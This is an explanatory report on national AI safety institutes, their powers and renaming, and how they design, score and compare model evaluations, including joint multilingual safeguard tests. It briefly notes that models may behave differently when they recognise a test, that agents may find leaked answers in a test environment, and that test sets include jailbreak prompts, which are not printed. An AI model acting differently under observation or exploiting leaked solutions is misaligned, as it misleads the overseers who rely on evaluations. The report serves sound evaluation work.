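# National AI Safety Institutes and How They Compare Evaluation and Contamination-Detection Methods

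## What national AI institutes do and what they measure

A national AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for testing them. These are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Chinese models that anyone can download. Most of the institutes began in 2023 and 2024 as "AI safety institutes", and several have since changed their names. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), where they compare methods and agree on guidance.

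The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the oldest of these bodies, evaluates the risks that models pose to national security and public safety, works on safeguards, and briefs policymakers. In one recent study, it measured how far open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models on cyber tasks. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

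Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The House Science Committee (2026) described US CAISI as a hub of technical expertise that evaluates the most advanced American and foreign models. US CAISI also writes guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI model than without one. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

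### Powers and resources

With one exception, national AI institutes cannot order a company to do something or punish it for refusing, as a regulator can. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, offers a comparison with car safety. The US highway safety agency crash-tests vehicles, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI institutes test models and often publish the results, but in most countries the developer decides whether to give the institute access.

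Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization also cannot compel compliance. Their committees negotiate written specifications and leave the testing to others, whereas an institute runs tests itself. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the testing centre is part of the standards agency and is assigned to help industry develop voluntary standards.

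Private evaluators, such as the Californian non-profit METR, do work similar to an institute's. The main difference is that a government can draw on knowledge that few private firms could assemble, much of it secret. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) describes a task force in which the US institute joined experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. The institutes' Network wrote its first best practice document for private evaluators, as *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains.

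The ten members differ a good deal in size and legal footing.

| Member and body | Host | Main tasks | Powers over developers | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing; advice to ministries and regulators | None | A$29.9 million committed in 2025 |
| Canada: Canadian AISI | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research funding, joint tests, public guidance | None | C$50 million over five years from 2024 |
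| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Supervision and evaluation of general-purpose models | Can demand information and access; the Commission can fine | Over 125 staff |
| France: INESIA | Defence and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate of the economy ministry | Coordination of evaluation work in existing state bodies | None | Uses staff of those bodies |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation guides, standards work, joint tests | None | – |
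| Kenya | Ministry for information and the digital economy | Joint tests, including in Swahili | None specific to AI | – |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing whole AI systems; joint tests | None | – |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Risk evaluation, policy research | None; the science ministry enforces the AI law | – |
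| UK: UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Model testing, safeguards and alignment research | None | Over 100 technical staff; about eight times the US budget |
| US: US CAISI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Model testing, guidance, voluntary standards | None | US$10 million a year |

The EU AI Office is the exception because it is a regulator. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, it supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce their duties. It can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and require access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

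An institute with such powers needs tests it can defend in court, because a developer that faces a fine can challenge it there, and its lawyers can attack the choice of questions, the settings and the scoring. A developer that disagrees with a finding by UK AISI can dispute it in public or ignore it. The results of an institute without such powers matter only to the extent that ministers, developers and other institutes believe them, and the institute can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models". Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reported agreements under which US CAISI can evaluate those companies' models before release.

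Agreements of this kind are easy to undo, and so is the American centre, because no statute authorises it. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists this weakness among the reasons Washington is falling behind the private sector. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order on voluntary testing before release that assigned the work to the Treasury and two security agencies. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the order did not mention US CAISI.

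ABC News put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. The British lead in funding is set to grow. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the UK government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for UK AISI, about sixteen times the US centre's annual allocation.

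### From "safety" to "measurement"

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Its goals were to evaluate existing systems, do basic safety research, and share information at home and abroad. NIST formally established a US AI Safety Institute in February 2024 to carry out parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. Governments announced a network of such institutes at a second summit in Seoul that May. The network's ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024 to launch it, with the US institute as chair.

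The members signed a mission statement there with four areas of work, which Jackson lists as research, testing, guidance on interpreting test results, and inclusion, meaning sharing tools so that more countries could take part. They and several non-profits announced over $11 million for research on AI-generated content, where the main concerns included child sexual abuse material and fraud. They also reviewed a first joint test of a Meta model. Some participants did not yet have an institute, including Australia, which announced one a year later.

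Institutes then began to drop the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* describes the change as a signal of its focus on national security. The government said at the time that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, objected to the removal of bias from its remit. This change of scope matters to anyone who looks to UK AISI for evidence on discrimination.

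The American institute became US CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and his department called it "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties.

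The Network followed in December 2025, dropping its original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way to keep the science of measurement in step with the technology. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress". Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, argued that models developed and used across the world need a global approach to evaluation.

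American officials described the purpose differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that US CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will continue to advocate for US interests. A member can hold that view and still agree with the others on how to score a test, which may be one attraction of a forum devoted to measurement.

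The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, and the British announcement uses the word only as part of the old name. The Network's work since then fits the new name. Members published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations in February 2026 and completed their first best practice document in July. Both concern how to test, and neither sets a limit on what a safe model may do. The older vocabulary is still used in places. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian AISI) keeps "safety" in its title, still uses the Network's former name, and lists fraud, impersonation and systems that hinder human oversight among the risks it studies.

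The US body has since changed its name again. In late September 2026, IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that the president intended to officially replace the term "artificial intelligence". By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). US CAISI here refers to the centre both before and after this change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has also lacked a permanent leader since a director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor had lasted only days.

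Critics fear that an institute so close to the president could alter or mute findings that displease the technology industry. Others think the move might bring it more prominence and money. The centre's publication record is harder evidence. In a letter of 26 June 2026 to two White House officials, Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that is too sweeping, because NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, as well as guidance on handling incidents and the draft on uplift. The record is compatible with a halt to reports on American models, which would still be a serious loss because other governments most need to compare those models.

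### The vocabulary of testing

Most of what the institutes produce starts from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The theory part of a driving test is a benchmark in this sense, because every candidate draws on the same bank of questions and faces the same pass mark. Changing the scoring rule creates a different benchmark, even if the questions and the name stay the same.

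Some benchmarks are capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and others are safeguard tests, which measure whether the protections around it stop it from doing those things for the wrong person. A model may do well on one and badly on the other. Similarly, testing whether a pharmacist knows which medicines form a deadly combination doesn't show whether they would hand them to a stranger with a plausible story. A refusal is a good result in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it can hide an ability that a determined user would find.

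Testers spend much of their time on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. They may give the model clearer instructions, more time to reason, a tool for running code, or several attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and testers can't detect this from the score alone. A low score therefore supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only when the testers can show how hard they tried to elicit it.

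Scoring is simple when the answer is a number or a letter. For a long essay or a plan of attack on a computer network, institutes often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge needs to be checked by having humans re-grade a sample of answers like those it will grade in the real test. If the human grades differ from the judge's, the institute has learned something about the judge but very little yet about the model being tested.

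A model's score can also overstate its ability if its training data included test questions, answers or close variants. This is called training contamination. It can happen without developers intending it, because they train models on vast quantities of text from the web, where copies of popular benchmarks appear in forums, papers and code repositories.

Solution contamination happens after training, when a model being tested finds the answer online or in a file left in the test environment. The risk is greater for AI agents because they can search the web, open files and run programs. Testers can remove the answer and repeat the test, which is easier than making a model unlearn its training data.

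Researchers use contamination detectors to estimate whether a model was trained on a given benchmark. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean benchmarks that it wrongly flags as contaminated. At a rate of 5%, a detector applied to 200 clean benchmarks will flag about ten. A held-out set, made up of test questions withheld from the public and from developers, is a useful control. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on equally hard held-out ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

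What a tester can check depends on their access to the model, which is usually divided into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access also includes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its training data.

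These levels of access matter most for detecting contamination. A tester who has the training data can search it for the test questions. With token probabilities, the tester can check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a question's exact wording. With outputs alone, the tester has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the model can complete a question from its first half. Developers of open-weight models usually release the weights but not the training data, so an institute may have full access to a model's weights and still have no direct way to check what the model was trained on.

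An institute that publishes a score, or receives one from a partner abroad, needs to know whether the two institutes' methods measure the same thing and whether the model was trained on the test. Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of solving any task in a benchmark on a single attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a score of about 30%. Another that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report about 83%, since the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. Both institutes have worked correctly, but a minister who compares the two scores will draw a false conclusion. Training on the test can also change the score. If the model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks, the institute that allows one attempt will report 44% instead of 30%, even though the model is no more capable.

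## Writing an evaluation that another institute can repeat

If one institute reports 30% for a model and another reports 83% because they allowed different numbers of attempts, they can find the cause in minutes, provided both recorded that number. Other differences take longer to trace, because a score also depends on the prompt, the scoring rule, the company that hosts the model and many smaller settings. To make an evaluation repeatable, an institute has to record these choices in enough detail for a second team to make the same ones.

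Institutes have two voluntary guides to what that record should contain. The first is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that US CAISI published on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it since. The second guide, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came out in July 2026 and still cites the January draft. It builds on that draft and adds detail, for example on elicitation, for evaluators who are independent of the model's developer.

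The Network's guide is narrower than its title suggests. It covers existing tests that software can grade, such as multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions marked by an LLM judge. It leaves out writing new test questions, safeguard tests, most issues specific to AI agents, and uplift studies. NIST is taking comments on uplift studies until 22 February 2027. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to turn to the third part of the NIST draft, which covers analysis and reporting.

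### What the members agreed in February 2026

The July guide grew out of the Network's meeting in San Diego. In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

1. Evaluators should set a clear objective before they develop or run a test.
2. They should report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
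3. They should test best-case performance or expected everyday use, depending on the objective.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately in the report.
6. They should make the headline findings clear to non-specialists.
7. They should strengthen validity, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
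8. They should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them.

The members asked only that evaluations be repeatable "in principle", which allows tests with secret questions.

They left five questions open. Should an evaluation start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm? What should evaluators prioritise when money and time run short? What should they share or withhold? How flexible should report templates be? How should evaluators test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

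By July, three members had published answers. INESIA, the French body, wrote about priorities. According to UK AISI, INESIA advised evaluators to ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems, and Canadian AISI wrote about what to share. Each post gives the view of a single member, and none covers risk models or templates.

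### Objective, construct and benchmark

An evaluator first has to state the purpose of the test, because different purposes call for different prompts, numbers of attempts and summary figures. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a computer network needs to measure the model's best performance. A ministry choosing a model for its help desk needs to measure typical performance, and perhaps the worst. If the evaluator skips this step, the mistake tends to show only in the final report, when it gives an average but the reader needed to know how bad the worst answers were.

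The objective should also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. The Network's guide deals largely with capability, so its advice on getting a model's best performance would distort a test of everyday behaviour.

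Next, the evaluator defines the measurement construct, the specific ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. A broad construct like "reasoning" can lead to more useful conclusions, but a narrow one is easier to test and defend. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". A science test that rejects correct answers because of a misplaced bracket also measures how well a model follows formatting rules. Evaluators can spot this problem by reading the failed answers. If many are right in substance, the test is not measuring its construct.

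The Network also regards preregistration as best practice. The team writes down, reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of the results report before it connects the model. This makes it harder to choose the objective after seeing the scores.

The next step is to choose a benchmark. A public one costs little to use and lets evaluators check their results against other teams' scores, but a private one is less likely to have leaked into training data. Whichever they choose, evaluators should read some of the items and look at the range of difficulty. A benchmark can't distinguish the leading models if they all score near zero, or if it is saturated and they all score between 95% and 98%. A baseline such as human performance also helps, because without one evaluators can't tell whether 10% is a strong result.

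Evaluators should also decide deliberately whether to use automatic grading. It is cheap and consistent, but it encourages them to test skills that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about.

### The protocol and the three sets of questions

The protocol specifies which items to include and how to word the prompts, query the model and score its output. Scoring should be the same for every model, because if two institutes use different rubrics or judges, their results will reflect differences in grading as well as differences between the models.

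Identical prompts make a test easier to repeat, and they suit a test under fixed conditions, for instance when a company will put one of several models behind an existing application. But a wording that works well for one model may work poorly for another, and the resulting low score is weak evidence of what the second model can do. In a test of maximum capability, evaluators should therefore adapt the prompt to each model. The result then depends partly on how much work they put into each prompt, so a fair comparison requires roughly equal effort for each model and a record of that effort.

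With either approach, evaluators should be suspicious of a ranking that changes with the set-up. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, the programs that let a model work as an agent. Its statistical model has a separate term for how well each model suits each scaffold on each benchmark, because this fit can change the ranking even when the models' average performance stays the same.

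The record should include some settings even if nobody changes them. It should name the company hosting the model, since hosts of the same model may allow inputs of different lengths or compress the weights to save money. It should also give the reasoning effort, since higher effort usually raises scores at extra cost, and say whether the safeguards were on.

Some evaluators set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero for a steadier score. Outputs can still vary because of how hosts batch requests, and Miller (2024) advises against the practice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At zero temperature, each chance moves to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated answers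 cannot reduce, from 1/12 to 1/4.

Elicitation takes trial and error, so evaluators need some items to experiment on. The Network suggests dividing the items into three sets, following a UK AISI protocol. Evaluators read an exploratory set of two to five items closely while getting the test to work. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items. Nobody looks at the final set, the other 20 to 30%, during tuning, and the reported score comes only from that set. An institute with 200 items might split them into sets of 4, 146 and 50.

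Tuning on the final set is among the most common and damaging mistakes in elicitation, according to the Network. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts on the same 100 items, and with each prompt the model has a 60% chance of getting any item right. Luck alone will spread the scores, with a standard deviation of about five points, and on average the best of the twenty will score about 69%. If the evaluator reports that figure, a second institute that runs the winning prompt on new items will get only about 60%, because the other nine points were luck. Evaluators who tune on a separate set will see the same drop between their tuning score and their final score.

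Splitting a benchmark into a tuning set and a final set makes the final score less precise. If a benchmark has only 100 items and 25 are kept for the final set, a score of 21 correct answers, or 84%, is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the absolute number of items. A few hundred items are plenty for tuning when a benchmark has thousands. If it has very few, it may be better to tune on a similar benchmark and keep all the items in the small one for the final score.

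### Running, logging and debugging

Institutes do not have to write all their evaluation software themselves. UK AISI's open-source tool Inspect and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, send questions to a model, handle errors and log the results. Both include many public benchmarks, and evaluators can replace one part of a test, such as the judge, without rewriting the rest.

Custom code offers more freedom but also more room for errors that nobody else will notice. Miller found that Inspect's built-in function computed standard errors correctly, whereas Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had applied a formula for right-or-wrong answers to tests that award partial credit. But a bug in shared software will affect every institute that uses it, so their agreement will not be evidence that the result is right.

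Evaluators should number the versions of their code so that a partner can tell a design change from a bug fix. They should also start with small runs, because ten questions will reveal a broken prompt template as well as ten thousand would, at a thousandth of the cost.

An institute that keeps only the average score saves storage and exposes fewer sensitive questions, but nobody can check its work later. The Network recommends keeping full logs of what the model and the judge did, along with the model version, host, settings and exact code version.

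Public reports of evaluations rarely include enough detail to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the published record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers could not compare it with another. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

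Evaluators should debug throughout the run, because an average score can hide many kinds of failure. A model may misread the instructions, refuse in a way that looks like a wrong answer, or find a leaked solution. The host may also be serving a degraded version of the model. Evaluators can catch a degraded model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. To catch the other failures, they have to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. In long runs, they can use a language model to scan the transcripts after checking its judgments against human ones.

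Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The report should include any output in which a model mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Accuracy on these questions or on similar ones

A report also has to state what its score estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all possible questions of that kind. If a model always gives the same answers, a single run establishes its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

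An institute that reruns a partner's questions is checking benchmark accuracy and should expect a score close to the partner's. One that writes new questions of the same kind is checking generalized accuracy, and its score can differ more even if neither institute made a mistake. Most claims about what a model can do are about generalized accuracy.

To estimate it, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model. This is a form of regression that can handle right-or-wrong outcomes and treats the difficulty of the questions as random. In its simplest form, such a model is:

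logit(pᵢⱼ) = aᵢ − dⱼ, where dⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The model's ability is aᵢ, and the question's difficulty is dⱼ, which the evaluator assumes follows a normal distribution with variance σ². *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) applies a statistical model from this family to language models' yes-or-no answers about 200 papers.

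Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the whole bell curve of question difficulty. If a is 2 and σ is 2, the model has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but its generalized accuracy is only about 77%, because harder questions lower its chances by more than easier ones can raise them.

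The NIST team compared the mixed model with the usual method on 22 AI models and three common benchmarks. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than the mixed model's. The mixed model's greater precision depends on extra assumptions, such as a bell-curve distribution, which evaluators have to check against their data.

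The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Human difficulty labels may therefore be a poor guide when an institute needs a benchmark hard enough for current models.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of the same 250. Miller found that accounting for this nearly doubled the standard error, and that accounting for shared passages in a reading test tripled it. Institutes that translate a benchmark for a joint test will have the same problem.

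*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the wording of the prompt as random too. This suits an institute that wants its result to hold up after a partner rewrites the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which gives readers reason to be wary of published scores.

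### Comparing two models

Suppose model A answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 89% for the model's generalized accuracy. Miller's simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 76% to 90%, so a report should name the method it uses. Model B answers 87 of the same questions correctly.

Models A and B were both right or both wrong on most of the questions, so those questions don't help determine which model is better. Of the remaining eight, B alone answered six correctly and A alone answered two correctly. If the models were equally good, each of these eight questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 29% of the time, so B's lead is not enough to conclude that B is better.

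With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the split is 60 to 20. The lead is still four points, but the test statistic z (the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum) rises from 1.4 to about 4.5. Equally good models would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries.

| | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 83% correct: 95% interval | 74% to 89% | 80.5% to 85.2% |
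| Model B, 87% correct: 95% interval | 79% to 92% | 84.8% to 88.9% |
| Only B correct | 6 | 60 |
| Only A correct | 2 | 20 |
| z for the paired comparison | 1.4 | 4.5 |

Many readers check instead whether the intervals overlap. At 1,000 questions they still overlap slightly, so this check would lead a reader to dismiss a difference supported by overwhelming evidence. Each interval includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, but both models answered the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels out in a paired comparison. In Miller's notation, the squared standard error of the difference is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. The comparison becomes more precise the more the models tend to do badly on the same questions.

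Checking for overlap is too strict even if the models answered different questions and r is zero, because one score would rarely be far too low while the other is far too high.

A paired comparison requires both models' results on every question. If an institute shares only its totals, its partners can make only the weaker, unpaired comparison. The NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items alongside the totals.

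Evaluators should also work out in advance how small a difference their test can detect. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Collecting several answers per question helps a smaller benchmark, but only to a limited extent. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, so a four-point lead would probably still go undetected.

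Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance threshold about two of those pairs will seem to differ even if all ten models are equally good. *evalci* (2026) presents a free tool that tests every pair and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Objections to the NIST draft

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that the draft neglects reliability. They point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail the same fifth of its tasks on every run, so users can learn not to give it those tasks. Another may fail a different fifth each time, which users can't tell from its average score.

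The researchers tested 14 models, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They want NIST to make reliability a separate objective, covering how consistent a model is between runs, how well it handles reworded instructions, how well it predicts its own failures, and how severe those failures are.

The group calls its findings preliminary, and they come from a few benchmarks and from models now at least a year old. The argument about averages doesn't depend on those findings, though. The main obstacle is cost, since five runs cost five times as much as one. The draft already lists the number of trials per item as a setting, but treats it mainly as a way to increase precision. The objection also applies to the Network's guide, which does much the same.

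The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups were more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a trial of the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers. The alliance concluded that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect the kinds of discrimination that housing law forbids, such as steering buyers to different areas by race. An evaluator could follow every step of the draft and still miss such discrimination. The groups want NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment.

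The letter gives no figures, but two of its practical findings directly affect repeatability. Manual checks of the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that a company may withdraw the model used as judge, making it impossible to rerun the same evaluation. An institute can guard against this by choosing an open-weight judge and keeping a copy. If it uses a commercial judge, it should keep a set of human-graded answers to check whether a replacement judge grades them the same way.

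## Running the same test in several countries

The Network has run three joint exercises, in which institutes from several countries gave the same models the same tests and compared the results. These comparisons offer unusually direct evidence of how much a score depends on the model and how much on the people testing it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the latest exercise as an effort to improve test methods, not to rank models. The dates and places below come from *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) and the exercises' own reports.

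| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024, San Francisco | February 2025, Paris | July 2025, Vancouver |
| Full report | November 2024 | June 2025, reissued January 2026 | July 2025, reissued January 2026 |
| Main question | Do institutes get the same score from the same model? | Do safeguards and LLM judges work outside English? | How should institutes test agents? |
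| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two agents for leakage and fraud, two for cyber, all unnamed |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; UK for cyber | Singapore for leakage and fraud; UK, EU and Australia for cyber |

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the text, and MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The teams used Inspect and Moonshot to learn how well the two tools work together.

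On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported a first score of 89.9% for Singapore against 96.4% for the US. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how the software extracted the final answer and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

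GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If Singapore used all of them, its first run counted about 133 answers as wrong and its corrected run about 50, so the method caused about 83 of the 133 apparent errors, or 62%. A token limit can cut the model off before it states its answer, and software that expects a bare number may reject a correct answer written as "18 dollars". The published account doesn't give the share of errors due to each setting, which the teams could have found by correcting one at a time.

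The British score, 94.8%, was still 1.6 points below the American one. The two institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors for a test of this length. If the margins are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error, even before accounting for both teams' use of the same questions. Some difference in method may have remained after the debugging.

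The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave).

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
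| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The British and American teams tested the same model, so the 9.4-point gap between their scores reflects differences in how they tested it. But the American team changed the reasoning and the instructions together and spent extra time improving its prompt, so nobody can tell which of these helped. The institutes addressed this by reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

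Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Part of that gap may come from the method, because the solved examples in the prompts were in English even when the question was in another language. The participants suggested writing the examples in the language of the question next time.

In the same month, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before release. The test covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The two institutes ran separate, complementary tests and pooled their findings. The work showed that two governments could examine an unreleased model together, but it provided less evidence than the GSM8K exercise about whether they would reach the same score.

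### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the second exercise, with teams from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 English prompts from three public benchmarks. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. The teams produced over 6,000 new prompts by translating these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using machine translation and checks by native speakers.

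Singapore ran the prompts through both models, and an LLM judge from a different model family graded the responses. People from the institutes then graded the same responses, and the published scores are based on these human labels. Each response received one label for whether it was acceptable and another for whether it was a refusal. A factual answer that doesn't help anyone commit a crime can be acceptable without being a refusal.

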